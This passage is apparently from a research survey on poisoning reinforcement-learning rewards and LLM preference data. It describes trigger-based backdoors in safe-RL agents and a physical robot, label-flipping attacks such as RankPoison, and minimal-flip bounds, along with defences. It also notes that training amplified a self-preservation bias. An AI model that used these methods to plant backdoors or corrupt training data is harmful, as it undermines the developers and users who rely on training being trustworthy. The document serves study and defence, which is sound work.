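The tests simulated a car, a simple point-shaped robot and a four-legged "ant". Each had to reach a goal while avoiding eight hazard areas and keeping its average cost to 25 or less. The trigger was a particular arrangement of five movable vases. When it appeared, the attacker wanted the machine to pursue the goal regardless of the hazards.

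The attacker first trained two ordinary policies, one with the limit and one without it. The backdoored agent then learned to imitate the unconstrained policy when the trigger was present and the constrained policy otherwise. In a typical result for the point robot, with the trigger in about one in ten training episodes, the average cost was 22.6 without the trigger and 45.9 with it. The average return rose from 15.9 to 21.7 because the robot can reach the goal faster by cutting through hazards.

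Guo and colleagues also tested the careful policies they had trained without a backdoor. The arrangement of the vases hardly changed these policies' costs, so the vases themselves don't explain the difference. For the corresponding point robot, the average cost was 26.2 with the vases in random places and 26.3 with them in the trigger positions.

Of the 45 backdoored agents, one for each combination of three machines, three ways of training the careful policy and five trigger frequencies, 40 met Guo and colleagues' conditions for both effectiveness and stealth. All five failures came when the trigger appeared in only one in 20 or one in 25 episodes. The conditions are lenient, however, because an attack counts as effective if the average cost with the trigger is above 25 and higher than without it. In one successful case, it was only 25.25. Costs also varied so much between episodes that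 some narrow successes could be due to chance.

The attack leaves the limit at 25, and the agent usually respects it until the trigger appears. An agent trained under a looser limit would also exceed 25 in ordinary conditions whenever that earned more reward. The agent learns to break the limit from the examples it imitates, while every reward and cost remains accurate, so strictly speaking the attack isn't reward poisoning.

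In a triggered episode, the agent behaves much as if its constraint had been loosened, with a higher task return and more violations. An audit of the reward function would find nothing wrong, and an ordinary safety test might favour the backdoored agent. In normal conditions, four of the nine careful policies trained without a backdoor exceeded the limit of 25, while most of the backdoored agents stayed below it.

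### From the simulator to a physical robot

A trigger looks the same every time in a simulation, but a real robot sees it from different angles and in different light. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained policies in a simulator and then ran them on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser distance sensor. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor. The robot was supposed to reach a goal without hitting anything, but the attacker wanted it to turn left, turn right, stop or drive straight at an obstacle when it saw the patch.

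Attacks that had done well in simulation did much worse here. With triggers in 5% of the training steps, SleeperNets made the robot perform the chosen movement in 21% of trials, TrojDRL in 35% and BadRL in 57%. The researchers' own attack, which trained the policy on many variations of the patch, succeeded in 84%. The robot still reached its goal in 89% of trials without the patch, compared with 91% for an unattacked robot. With a second learning algorithm, SleeperNets fell to 12% and the researchers' attack to 76%.

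Variation in the patch seems to account for much of the advantage. When Huang and colleagues used a single fixed pattern in their own attack, its success fell from 84% to 43%. They argue that the attacker can't control the laser readings, which change from trial to trial, so a fixed image is part of a different overall observation each time.

The poor result for SleeperNets is weaker evidence about reward poisoning than it appears. SleeperNets depends on false rewards, but Huang and colleagues don't allow their attacker to change the reward function. This restriction, like the move to a real room, may have lowered its score. The new attack adds a training step that pushes the policy directly towards the chosen movement, rather than working through rewards. Adding this step requires control of the training program, but Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who can only insert images into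 a small part of the training data.

### Dose, response and access

Simulators are well suited to measuring how an attack's effect changes with its size. In motorway merging, with no limit on the range of rewards, SleeperNets achieved a success rate above 95% when the trigger appeared in 0.25% of observations. TrojDRL needed ten times as many triggers to exceed 90%, and the agent's normal return then fell by 11%. On the TurtleBot3, raising the share of triggered training steps from 5% to 10% increased the new attack's success rate from 84% to 89%. Raising it to 15% added less than one percentage point and reduced the robot's success rate at its real task to 82%.

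More poisoning doesn't always make an attack more effective. When poisoned rewards had to stay within the normal range, the SleeperNets attack on Frogger succeeded in 46% of cases with triggers in 0.1% of steps, but in none with triggers in 0.3%. Developers therefore can't assume that an attack that fails at one poisoning rate will also fail at a lower one.

These experiments assume the attacker already has access, so they don't show whether anyone could carry out the attacks in practice. In Majadas and colleagues' experiments, the attacker can read and replace rewards before they reach the agent. SleeperNets requires the attacker to control the victim's training system. SleeperNets defends this assumption by citing 5,175 breaches from a 2024 report by Verizon, the telecommunications company, but doesn't say whether any of them affected reinforcement learning. Even an attacker who changes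 only 0.001% of observations must have access to the whole training run to make those changes in the right places.

Some routes require less of the attacker. Guo and colleagues' attacker is a contractor or a supplier of ready-made models, whom the customer has chosen to trust. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) considers a developer who supplies a simulator and subtly changes how it behaves. This developer never sees or alters the agent's rewards, so protecting the rewards alone would not have stopped the attack. The resulting backdoors worked as well as earlier ones or better, and the researchers triggered them on real robots. None of these experiments estimates how many training systems an attacker could reach through these routes.

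## Learning well from rewards known to be corrupted

The agents in most of these experiments treated every reward as true. A learner that allows for false rewards can sometimes find a good policy, but only if it has some information about how the rewards were corrupted.

Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can't reliably learn well from corrupted rewards without some knowledge of the true reward or the corruption. If every true reward and every kind of corruption is possible, any learner's worst-case regret, measured in true reward, is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

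The proof pairs each possible world with another in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and a different corruption produces the same observed rewards. Suppose the house robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. Either those are the true rewards, or the shower is really worth 0 and the kitchen 1. The robot behaves the same way in both cases because it observes the same rewards. If it spends 70 of 100 steps in the shower, it loses 30 when the observed rewards are true and 70 when they are false. To minimize its worst-case loss, it has to split its time evenly and lose 50 either way, which is no better than ignoring the rewards and choosing rooms by coin toss.

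Limiting the number of corrupt states doesn't solve the problem by itself. Everitt and colleagues consider a learner that treats observed rewards only as evidence and maximises the true reward it expects. They construct tasks in which at most two states are corrupt and the learner can reach any state and stay there. Its average loss per step can still approach 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, that limit is 0.99 out of a possible 1. The learner can't find out which states are corrupt, so it settles on the state that looks best, even though the reward observed there may be false.

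A quantilising agent, which is less greedy, does better. It visits every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold and stays there. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, its average loss is at most about 0.06 per step. The same formula gives a limit of 0.19 if 1% are corrupt. The guarantee requires many good states. Ordinary random exploration doesn't offer this protection, because random actions will usually lead to a corrupt state if most of the available actions do.

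The delivery robot illustrates this for a loosened constraint. Cutting the garden penalty from 8 to 3.9 leaves the permitted route's reported reward at 6 but raises the short route's from its true value of 2 to 6.1. If both routes clear the threshold, a quantilising robot is equally likely to settle on either, so it is less likely than a reward maximiser to exploit the change, even though it hasn't detected it.

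### Learning about one state from another

An ordinary agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, so its only evidence about the shower comes from the faulty sensor there. Everitt and colleagues call feedback "decoupled" when the agent can learn about a state's reward while in a different state. The robot might ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is worthwhile.

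Suppose two states, A and B, each have a reward of 0 or 1, and an agent knows that at most one of them gives false reports. If the agent is told in both states that A is worth 0 and B is worth 1, it can be certain of both values, because if either were wrong, both states would be giving false reports. An ordinary agent learns only A's reward in A and only B's in B. If it observes the same two values, three possibilities remain: both are correct, A is really worth 1, or B is really worth 0.

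More generally, an agent that can travel between all the states can learn every true reward if, for each state, it can get either a report from a place that is certain to be free of corruption or reports from more than twice as many places as could be corrupt. With up to three corrupt places, seven reports are enough, because at least four must be right.

Everitt and colleagues think two sources could realistically meet these conditions: careful human evaluations in the laboratory and stories that convey what people value. Watching a supervisor act helps less, because the supervisor's choices mostly reveal the value of nearby states.

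The guarantee covers faults that depend on where the agent is. If the agent gets the same false report everywhere, it can't distinguish this from a world with no corruption. This happens with a loosened garden penalty when all the reports come from the edited reward function, since the robot would be told that a crossing earns 6.1 wherever it asked. A person at the depot who remembers that the garden is off limits would give a different answer. Decoupled feedback can therefore expose a loosened constraint, but only if somebody has kept the original constraint outside the edited file.

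### Correcting random errors

When rewards are wrong at random, a learner can use the error rates instead of a second source of evidence. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020) describes the errors with a confusion matrix, a table of the probability of observing each reward level given the true level.

With only two levels, r₊ and r₋, the table comes down to two numbers. The probability that a high reward appears as a low one is e₊, and the probability that a low reward appears as a high one is e₋. The learner replaces each observed reward with a corrected value:

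observed r₊ becomes [(1 − e₋)r₊ − e₊r₋] / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

observed r₋ becomes [(1 − e₊)r₋ − e₋r₊] / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0 and each flips with probability 0.2. An observed 1 becomes 0.8/0.6, or 4/3, and an observed 0 becomes −0.2/0.6, or −1/3. Neither value is ever the true reward, but their averages are correct:

when the true reward is 1: 0.8 × 4/3 + 0.2 × (−1/3) = 1

when the true reward is 0: 0.2 × 4/3 + 0.8 × (−1/3) = 0

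Without the correction, the averages would be 0.8 and 0.2. The flips shrink the gap between the rewards and add a constant, and the constant is harmless only if the alternatives being compared last equally long. With three or more reward levels, errors can change which level has the highest average. The learner then corrects for these errors by multiplying the list of levels by the inverse of the confusion matrix.

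The corrected rewards vary more than the observed ones. The two corrected values are 5/3 apart instead of 1, which raises the variance from 0.16 to 0.44. To estimate one reward with a standard error of 0.1, the learner needs about 45 observations, where a single true reward would be enough. If the flip probability is 0.4, the corrected values are 3 and −2, the variance is 6, and the learner needs 600 observations. At 0.5, the observed rewards carry no information and the formula divides by zero. Wang, Liu and Li suggest mixing corrected and observed rewards, which reduces the variance but adds some bias.

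Developers seldom know the error rates, but the learner can estimate them. It collects repeated rewards for each action in each state, treats the most common value as the true one, and counts how often other values appear. This works only if the true reward for an action is always the same and appears more often than any false value.

Wang, Liu and Li changed some of the +1 rewards to −1 in CartPole, where the highest possible score was 200. At the highest noise level for which they tabulate scores, a standard deep Q-learning agent averaged 17 without correction, 186 with correction based on known error rates, and 189 with correction based on estimated ones. Across five Atari games, correction based on estimated error rates raised average scores by 85% at an error rate of 10% and by 81% at 30%. At 30%, the score in Carnival more than quadrupled, but the score in Seaquest fell from 409 to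 262.

The method assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true reward, not on the agent's situation or what it has learned. An attacker can keep the same overall error rate but aim every flip at one action. If each 0 for that action arrives as a 1, the learner "corrects" it to 4/3, making the false reward larger. An adaptive attacker can also change targets as the agent learns, so error rates estimated early in training become misleading.

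A loosened constraint makes the estimate fail for a simpler reason. The observed reward for crossing the garden is always 6.1, so the rewards are consistent and the learner estimates an error rate of zero.

### Answer checks and preference labels

Suppose a developer marks a sample by hand and finds that an automatic answer check fails 20% of right answers and passes 10% of wrong ones. Wang, Liu and Li's formula changes the reward for a pass from 1 to 1.29 and the reward for a fail from 0 to −0.14. Right answers then average a reward of 1 again, and wrong answers average 0.

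In GRPO, this correction has no effect, because subtracting the group's average and dividing by the standard deviation cancel it out. In the variant that leaves out the division, the correction multiplies every weight by 1.43, much like a larger learning step. The correction could still be useful there if the check is less reliable for some subjects than others, since problems in the less reliably checked subjects would otherwise count for too little. These conclusions follow from the arithmetic and don't come from an experiment.

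The correction can't fix a check that always rejects correct answers in an unusual format. Within a group, such a check favours the same kind of answer every time, and two average error rates don't show which kind.

Marking answers by hand, however, can reveal a loosened constraint. If someone deletes a test from the check, the next developer to mark a sample against the original requirements will find that a larger share of wrong answers pass. The formula alone would treat the extra passes as random errors.

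A similar correction exists for preference labels. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on these labels without a separate reward model, by minimising a loss that measures how badly the model fits them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version for labels that flip with a known probability ε:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss with the given label − ε × loss with the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε)

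With ε at 0.2, the weights on the two losses are 4/3 and −1/3, the same as before. According to the guide, flip rates of 5% to 20% cover most real annotation noise. Like the reward correction, the formula assumes random flips, but an attacker like the one Yang, Xu and Lai study chooses which labels to flip.

Random label noise mainly increases the amount of data the learner needs. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), random noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 preference labels, but the results still followed the same mathematical trend as with clean labels, with a slightly looser fit. The researchers suspect that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

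Label noise can also distort a constraint that an agent learns from preferences. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports tests in simulated robot navigation and driving with noise levels of up to 30%. Noise moved the learned costs further from the true ones for both the paper's method and a standard one. The tests measured this distance, which doesn't show whether the learned constraint became looser or stricter.

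### Working backwards from the attack

Deliberate changes to rewards can leave a pattern that random errors don't. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies an attacker who knows the task and wants a target policy to beat every alternative by a chosen margin. The attacker achieves this with the smallest possible change to the rewards, measured by the straight-line distance between the lists of true and false rewards.

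The agent receives the complete poisoned reward function, and the best policy under it must be the attacker's target. An attacker who changes the rewards as little as possible stops once an alternative trails the target by exactly the required margin, so an alternative that trails by that amount might be better under the true rewards. The attacker had no reason to hold back an alternative that trails by more. To defend itself, the agent works out every true reward function that could have led this attacker to produce the poisoned one, then chooses the policy whose worst-case performance across those functions is best.

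Suppose the attacker wants the delivery robot to prefer the short route by a margin of 1. The smallest change lowers the permitted route from 6 to 3.5 and raises the short one from 2 to 4.5. If the robot knows the margin, it can tell that a gap of exactly 1 is suspicious. The possible true rewards are:

permitted route = 3.5 + x, short route = 4.5 − x, where x is zero or more

If the robot takes the short route on more than half its trips, its average true reward falls without limit as x grows. If it takes the permitted route on at least half, the worst case is x = 0, where each additional permitted trip lowers its average slightly. The robot therefore does best in the worst case by splitting its trips evenly, which guarantees an average of 4. With the true rewards of 6 and 2, it also averages 4, whereas it would have averaged 2 if it had trusted the poisoned rewards.

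In a four-state example from Banihashem and colleagues, the best policy has a true score of 0.34, and the defence scores 0.03. The attacker's target scores −0.42, although a caption appears to swap this figure with the target's score under the poisoned rewards. Banihashem and colleagues also prove that, when the agent knows the margin, the defence's true score is never lower than its score under the poisoned rewards, so the agent can calculate a guaranteed minimum without knowing the true rewards.

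This guarantee doesn't assume a limit on the size of the attack, but it does assume that the agent knows a lot about the attacker. The agent must know how the attacker measures changes and that the attacker makes the smallest change possible. To use the method, it must also know the margin, or at least an upper limit on it. Even then, the defence can do worse than the attacker's target.

This model is a poor fit for loosened constraints. Cutting the garden penalty to 3.9 changes the reported rewards for the two routes to 6 and 6.1. An agent that assumes the margin is at most 0.2 treats this gap of 0.1 as possible tampering and splits its trips evenly, as it would whenever uncorrupted rewards are nearly tied. Deleting the penalty changes the reported rewards to 6 and 10. That gap is far larger than this attacker would have needed, so the agent accepts the rewards and crosses the garden on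 every trip.

### Planning for a range of possible rewards

A designer without a model of the attacker can instead assume that the true reward function lies within some distance of the reported one. The agent then maximises its return under the worst function in that range. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the range contains many functions that differ only by potential-based shaping and so rank every policy the same way. A search for the worst function can waste many steps moving between these equivalent functions. Their method trains a neural network to estimate the shaping part and subtracts it, which leaves one representative of each group of equivalent functions.

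The tests covered eight simulated tasks, including walking robots, two Atari games and a robotic hand that manipulates a pen. With accurate rewards, the method raised the average return by 17.6% over one robust baseline and by 39.0% over another. In the second comparison, the return more than doubled for the HalfCheetah robot, while it rose by between 12% and 37% on the other tasks.

The results with false rewards are less encouraging. Liu and colleagues added random shifts to the training rewards so that walking backwards could also be rewarded. At the strongest setting for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, the method's return was −188 and the baseline's was −260. Both had returns of around 3,000 with accurate rewards, so neither had learned the intended task. When they added the shaping part back in stages, the return fell steadily from −188 to −260, which is good evidence that removing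 it caused the improvement.

This kind of caution doesn't target any particular part of the reward. In the garden example, suppose the agent allows for true rewards within a straight-line distance of 1 from the reported pair. With reports of 6 and 6.1, the safest plan is to divide its trips almost evenly, so that no single error can do much harm. With reports of 6 and 10, the safest plan is to cross every time. The more someone loosens the constraint, the less this method protects it.

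### Discounting disputed rewards

If several estimates of a reward disagree, the learner can give that reward less weight. Singha scores each action by dividing its average estimated value by a measure of disagreement:

score = average value / [1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h)]

Here σ_m is the standard deviation among several value estimates that start from different random settings, and σ_h is the standard deviation among the human ratings, which Singha simulated with three artificial annotators. The constants λ, α and β set how strongly disagreement counts. The method assumes that false rewards tend to be the ones on which the estimates disagree.

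Singha tested the agent in grids containing a goal worth 10 and traps that each offered a tempting reward. On the largest grid, the agent visited traps 274 times over the last 100 episodes, 93.6% fewer than a standard agent's 4,289.5. Its average reward was 1.23, against about 166 for the standard agent. Singha says the low figure is intentional, because the agent avoids the traps' high rewards. But an agent that regularly reached a goal worth 10 should have earned more than 1.23, so it may have avoided the traps partly by achieving very little.

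Singha also reports almost no safety violations with 10% to 30% annotation noise, while other methods deteriorated steadily. The noise was random, so this is evidence of robustness to careless annotators, but not to an attacker who can make all of them agree.

Loosening the penalty also makes the estimates agree, because after enough garden crossings they all settle on 6.1 and the discount disappears. Independent annotators could prevent this. If two of them rate a crossing at 6.1 and the third still applies the old penalty and rates it at 2, the standard deviation is about 2.4. With λ and β set to 1, the score for crossing falls to about 1.8, well below the permitted route's 6. One annotator who still applies the old penalty would be enough, provided that all three agree about the permitted route.

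### Training a learner against attackers

A learner can also train on poisoned rewards. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* trains a neural network to predict the best next action from a history of actions and rewards. The network trains on many different tasks, and in each one an attacker simultaneously learns to mislead it.

In the main test, each learner chose among five options, each with its own average reward, for 500 steps. The attackers falsified the reward on about 40% of steps. The trained network's regret was between 24 and 30, depending on which learner the attacker had practised against. Four standard algorithms, two of them designed for corrupted rewards, had regrets of 79 to 106. The same network without training against attackers had regrets of 55 to 64, so that training accounts for a large part of the improvement.

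The protection was fairly specific to the kind of attack. When the false amounts were random instead of learned, the trained network did slightly worse than every other method. An adaptive attacker, which could respond to the history, raised the network's regret to 88, about as high as that of the standard algorithms. Training against adaptive attackers reduced this to 37, but regret on tasks with no attack rose from about 14 to 21, with wide variation between runs.

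In a grid with two goals, the trained network earned a reward of 242 when facing an attacker that had trained against it, and a standard policy-gradient method earned 237, a difference within the margin of error. But the standard method needed 100 episodes of practice on each task, while the network could start on a new task straight away.

This training requires tasks with true rewards and a reliable source of correct actions. In the five-option test, replacing 30% of the demonstrated actions with the second-best choice raised regret to between 41 and 46.

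In these attacks, about 60% of the rewards in the history were still true. But a loosened penalty changes the reward for every garden crossing, so the history contains no true crossing rewards for the network to compare with the false ones. The network could detect the corruption only if it had learned from its training tasks that crossings are never worth 6.1. Developers could include loosened constraints among the practice attacks, but they would need a reliable copy of the original constraint to supply the correct action for each case.

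## Experiments that corrupt preference data

If someone cuts the delivery robot's garden penalty, a developer can check it against the original number, but there is seldom a correct answer to check a preference label against, because honest people can disagree about which of two answers is better. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* that even checking labels by hand can't reliably find the false ones, since a strange label may reflect an unusual taste.

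### From a false label to behaviour

In the usual method, a false label passes through two stages of training before it changes what a language model writes, and the first stage trains the reward model. Suppose ten people compare answers A and B, and eight prefer A. A reward model fitted only to this pair would score A higher by log(8/2), about 1.39, because that gap predicts an 80% preference. If an attacker flips three of the eight labels that favor A, the gap falls to zero. If the attacker flips a fourth, B leads by about 0.41.

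Most pairs have only one label, and the reward model fits them all together, so a false label competes with true labels on similar pairs. The strength of each label's push depends on the current gap between the two responses' scores. When response A leads response B by 3, a true label for A pushes the gap up with a strength of only 0.05, while a false label for B pushes it down with a strength of 0.95. The two strengths add up to 1 whatever the gap.

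The second stage trains the language model on the reward model's scores, usually with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The best policy then has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(r/τ)

Here r is the answer's score and τ sets the strength of the penalty. With τ at 0.1, raising one answer's score by 0.1 multiplies its odds relative to any other answer by about 2.7. Raising it by 0.5 multiplies them by about 148, so a modest error in the reward model can cause a large change in behaviour.

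DPO skips the separate reward model and uses τ × log(new probability / starting probability) as an answer's score, so training on a false label directly makes the worse answer more likely. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) notes that DPO and training with a separate reward model have the same best policy in theory. But developers can test a reward model before the language model learns from it, whereas with DPO the damage is already in the language model.

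### Longer answers from 5% of the labels

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RankPoison, an early attack of this kind. The researchers trained LLaMA-7B, a small language model, on an open dataset of about 330,000 comparisons labelled for harmlessness. The attacker wanted longer answers, which cost users more because many providers charge by the token. RankPoison flipped 5% of the labels, choosing pairs that would teach the model to write longer answers while affecting its safety as little as possible. For comparison, the researchers also flipped 5% at random from the pairs in which the shorter answer had won.

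| Training labels | Average answer, in tokens | Longer than the clean model's answer | Answers rated harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 63 | – | 7.4% |
| 5% flipped at random | 74 | 57% | 13.7% |
| 5% chosen by RankPoison | 86 | 73% | 9.9% |
| RankPoison, after filtering | 77 | 65% | 12.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the attack left safety intact. The poisoned reward model was only one percentage point worse at picking the safer answer, and a clean reward model scored the poisoned model's answers slightly higher than before. But the share of harmful answers rose by a third, so the conclusion is justified only in comparison with random flipping. In a variant of the attack, the share was 8.3%, but the researchers chose the labels for that variant with the same moderation model they used to measure harm.

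The random flips also matter because the labels recorded which answer was less harmful, and so taught the model a constraint. An attack aimed only at length nearly doubled the share of harmful answers, in effect loosening that constraint by accident.

The filter removed the 5% of training examples that the model fitted worst. This reversed part of the increase in answer length but also made the answers more harmful. One likely reason is that the attack avoided pairs with a large gap in score. A false label on a pair with a gap of 3 has a loss of about 3.05 and stands out. On a pair with no gap, true and false labels both have a loss of 0.69.

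Wang and colleagues also tried a backdoor by flipping labels only for questions that began with a common word. The poisoned model wrote longer answers than the clean model to 70% of those questions, but also to 54% of the others. The share of harmful answers to the other questions rose from 8.5% to 14.3%, so an ordinary safety test could have revealed that something was wrong.

### Promoting a single answer

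Wu and colleagues gave their attacker the narrower goal of making the reward model rank one particular answer above or below the rest. To test promotion, they chose the answer that a clean reward model scored lowest. With a LLaMA-7B reward model and 30,000 safety comparisons, flipping about 90 labels (0.3%) succeeded 100% of the time in both directions. The reward model's accuracy on other comparisons barely changed.

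The researchers ran this experiment only once because it required so much computation. They think the dataset was vulnerable because it contains many nearly identical answers to a limited set of prompts, so an attacker can promote one answer by flipping labels on similar ones.

The error persisted through the second stage of training. For a randomly chosen target, the finished language model gave the attacker's answer less than 1% of the time without an attack, 93% of the time with 1% of labels flipped, and 99% of the time with 5% flipped.

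Other kinds of data were harder to corrupt. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, promotion succeeded about 90% of the time with 10% of labels flipped. In two other robot tasks, flipping the same share worked only a little over 50% of the time. For product recommendations, the attack needed 5% of labels flipped to succeed every time against a neural network and 10% against a simpler linear model. The 0.3% figure therefore shows how vulnerable repetitive datasets can be, but it isn't a general threshold.

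### The fewest flips for a target policy

Kusaka and colleagues study how few preference labels an attacker has to flip. Their attacker starts with a working attack and looks for one that flips fewer labels but trains the same reward model.

Suppose there are N comparisons and the reward is a weighted sum of n features. For each comparison, θ_O gives the probability that the original labels favour the first answer, and θ_A gives the probability after the known attack. The matrix Φ has one column per comparison, containing the first answer's features minus the second's. The weights that best fit the labels depend on them only through Φθ, which is a list of n sums. Any other labels with the same n sums train the same reward model. The cheapest changes ζ therefore solve this problem:

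minimise ‖ζ‖ subject to Φζ = Φ(θ_A − θ_O) and −θ_O ≤ ζ ≤ 1 − θ_O

The first condition keeps the sums the same as in the known attack, and the second keeps every probability between 0 and 1. If ‖ζ‖ is the sum of the absolute changes, it is the number of flips. This is another convex program.

A made-up case with one feature, length, shows how an attack can get the same result with fewer flipped labels. In four comparisons, the first answer is longer by 1, 1, 1 and 3 units, and it wins each time. The length differences in the comparisons it wins add up to 6. A crude attack flips the first three labels, which reduces this sum to 3 and makes the best-fitting weight on length zero. Flipping only the fourth label also reduces the sum to 3, so it trains the same reward model with one flip instead of three. If a second feature distinguished the fourth pair from the others, flipping only the fourth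 label would no longer have the same effect as flipping the first three.

This is why large datasets with few features are easier to corrupt. With 160,800 comparisons and 3,072 features, the attacker has to match only 3,072 sums and can choose among a great many combinations of labels.

The bounds use d = θ_A − θ_O, the changes in the known attack, and Pd, the part of those changes that affects the fitted reward. P is a projection that removes everything Φ turns into zero. When ‖ζ‖ counts flips, the lower bound is:

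fewest flips ≥ (sum of the squared entries of Pd) / (largest entry of Pd, ignoring sign)

In the example, Pd is (−0.25, −0.25, −0.25, −0.75), so the bound is 0.75/0.75 = 1, which is exactly what the cheaper attack needs. If θ_O + Pd stays between 0 and 1, as it does here, Pd is itself a permitted change and its size, 1.5, is an upper limit. Otherwise Kusaka and colleagues mix Pd with the known attack:

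fewest flips ≤ the smaller of ‖(α\*d + ᾱPd)/(α\* + ᾱ)‖ and ‖d‖

Here α\* is how far the worst entry of θ_O + Pd falls outside the range from 0 to 1, and ᾱ is the smallest distance from any entry of θ_A to 0 or 1. If every comparison has a single label, θ_A contains only zeros and ones, so ᾱ is zero and the upper bound equals the cost of the known attack. The bound then does not guarantee a saving, although one may still be possible. In simulations, savings appeared once there were about five times as many comparisons as features.

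Kusaka and colleagues then took RankPoison attacks that flipped 5% of the preference labels in real datasets, reduced the number of flips, and trained models with DPO. "Added length" is the average increase in response length over a model trained on clean labels.

| Dataset and model | Comparisons per feature | Flips saved | Added length, full attack | Added length, reduced attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
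| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama 2 13B | 14 | 8% | 25% | 37% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama 2 7B | 18 | 11% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13% | 44% | 40% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 2 13B | 31 | 20% | 163% | 127% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 2 7B | 39 | 30% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30% | 55% | 27% |

The saving grows with the number of comparisons per feature, as the theory predicts. There was no saving on a third dataset, which had fewer training comparisons than features. On HH-RLHF the attack also became weaker, and with Phi-3.5-mini it lost half its effect, so part of the saving reflects a weaker attack.

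The theory also assumes fixed features, but DPO training changes the whole model. If the features could adapt in whatever way suited the attacker, the n sums could shrink to one and the attack could need much less corrupted data. Kusaka and colleagues consider that case too pessimistic to be realistic.

### When no small attack can work

In a May 2026 study of offline training, Yang and colleagues give conditions under which a DPO dataset is safe from any attack that flips K labels. The study covers policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a set of features, apart from a normalising term. For these policies, flipping a label shifts the gradient (the direction in which training pushes the model) by a fixed vector, for the same reason that the true and false pushes earlier always differed by 1.

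Let g be the gradient of the clean training loss at the attacker's target policy. To make training settle there, the attacker has to find flips whose vectors add up to −g. No vector is longer than 2β, where β plays the role of τ, so:

number of flips ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)

A second condition takes account of the vectors' directions. No attack with K flips can succeed if

(‖g‖ − ε)² > B² × [K + μK(K − 1)]

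where ε is the error the attacker will tolerate, B is the length of the longest vector, and μ measures how closely the two most similar vectors line up, from 0 to 1. Suppose ‖g‖ is 2, β is 0.1, B is 0.2 and ε is zero. The attacker needs at least 10 flips if the vectors can all point the same way, at least 21 if μ is 0.2, and at least 100 if they are all at right angles. Variety in the comparisons thus protects a dataset, which fits Wu and colleagues' explanation of why repetitive safety data was so easy to corrupt.

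Yang and colleagues tested two methods of finding which labels to flip on small samples of human preferences. In the test that both methods shared, which used 50 comparisons, each recovered all seven flips that the researchers had used to construct the target. Retraining on the attacked labels moved the policy about 0.22 from the clean one, and the attacked policies in these tests ended up about 0.01 from their targets. The researchers had built each target from a known set of flips, so a solution always existed, but an attacker who starts with a policy in mind can't be sure that one does. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), which uses one of the same methods to test defences, notes that a fixed budget may not be enough to reach a fully opposite target, and it also uses targets part of the way there.

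An attacker who adds new comparisons instead of flipping existing ones may need a lot of them. Yang and colleagues cite a theoretical result from *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) that the number of added comparisons has to grow in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

### Honest labels that amplify a bias

*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that preference training can strengthen an unwanted bias even when people label honestly. Developers often collect labels on the model's own answers, and a label records which answer a person preferred but not why. If the model's better answers also tend to contain a bias, people who choose them for their quality will favour the bias too.

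To create this situation, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that, for certain prompts, it gave either good answers that repeatedly mentioned "AI" or poor answers that didn't. GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst became a training pair. Only the better answer mentioned AI in 41% of pairs, and only the worse answer did in 0.1%. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79% of the time, so the imbalance didn't come from a preference for the word itself. Human labellers produced a similar imbalance, of 36% to 1.3%.

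The reward model trained on these pairs scored the version with "AI" higher in 77% of new pairs with similar content. Both reinforcement learning and DPO raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to 100%. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised it from 20% to 60%. That method also amplified nine other biases, including brand promotion, sexist claims and self-preservation.

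The link between bias and quality drove the effect. When biased answers were only slightly better, choosing from 16 candidates raised the bias from 11% to 33%, and when they were no better, it didn't rise. Four outside reward models that did not favor the word still selected biased answers more often as the number of candidates grew, because those answers were better. A reward model trained on the skewed labels also raised the bias in two models without the link, from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. Mixing 5% of skewed pairs into an ordinary dataset also caused amplification.

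Alignment tampering has much the same effect as poisoning. The reward model learns to reward something the designer never intended, while the answers score better on quality. But no one falsifies a label, so there are no false labels to correct. In that respect it is like the case of the robotic claw, where human judges truthfully reported what the camera showed. Alignment tampering also doesn't require an outside attacker with a target policy.

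However, Hahm and colleagues had to train the link into the model, and a malicious supplier of the starting model could do the same. They say it is still unknown whether such links arise in ordinary training. Their results are strong evidence of what training does when such a link exists, but they don't show how common these links are.

### Who could change the labels, and what would stop them

The attackers in RankPoison and both theoretical studies can read the whole dataset before deciding what to flip. A paid annotator sees much less. Wu and colleagues report that 70 people labelled the open safety dataset of about 330,000 pairs, an average of about 4,700 each, or 1.4%. Flipping 5% would take four annotators, who would have to reverse nearly every label they gave and couldn't pick the most useful pairs from the whole dataset. These limits don't apply to an intruder who can edit the stored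 file or to someone who alters the rubric of a language-model judge that produces the labels.

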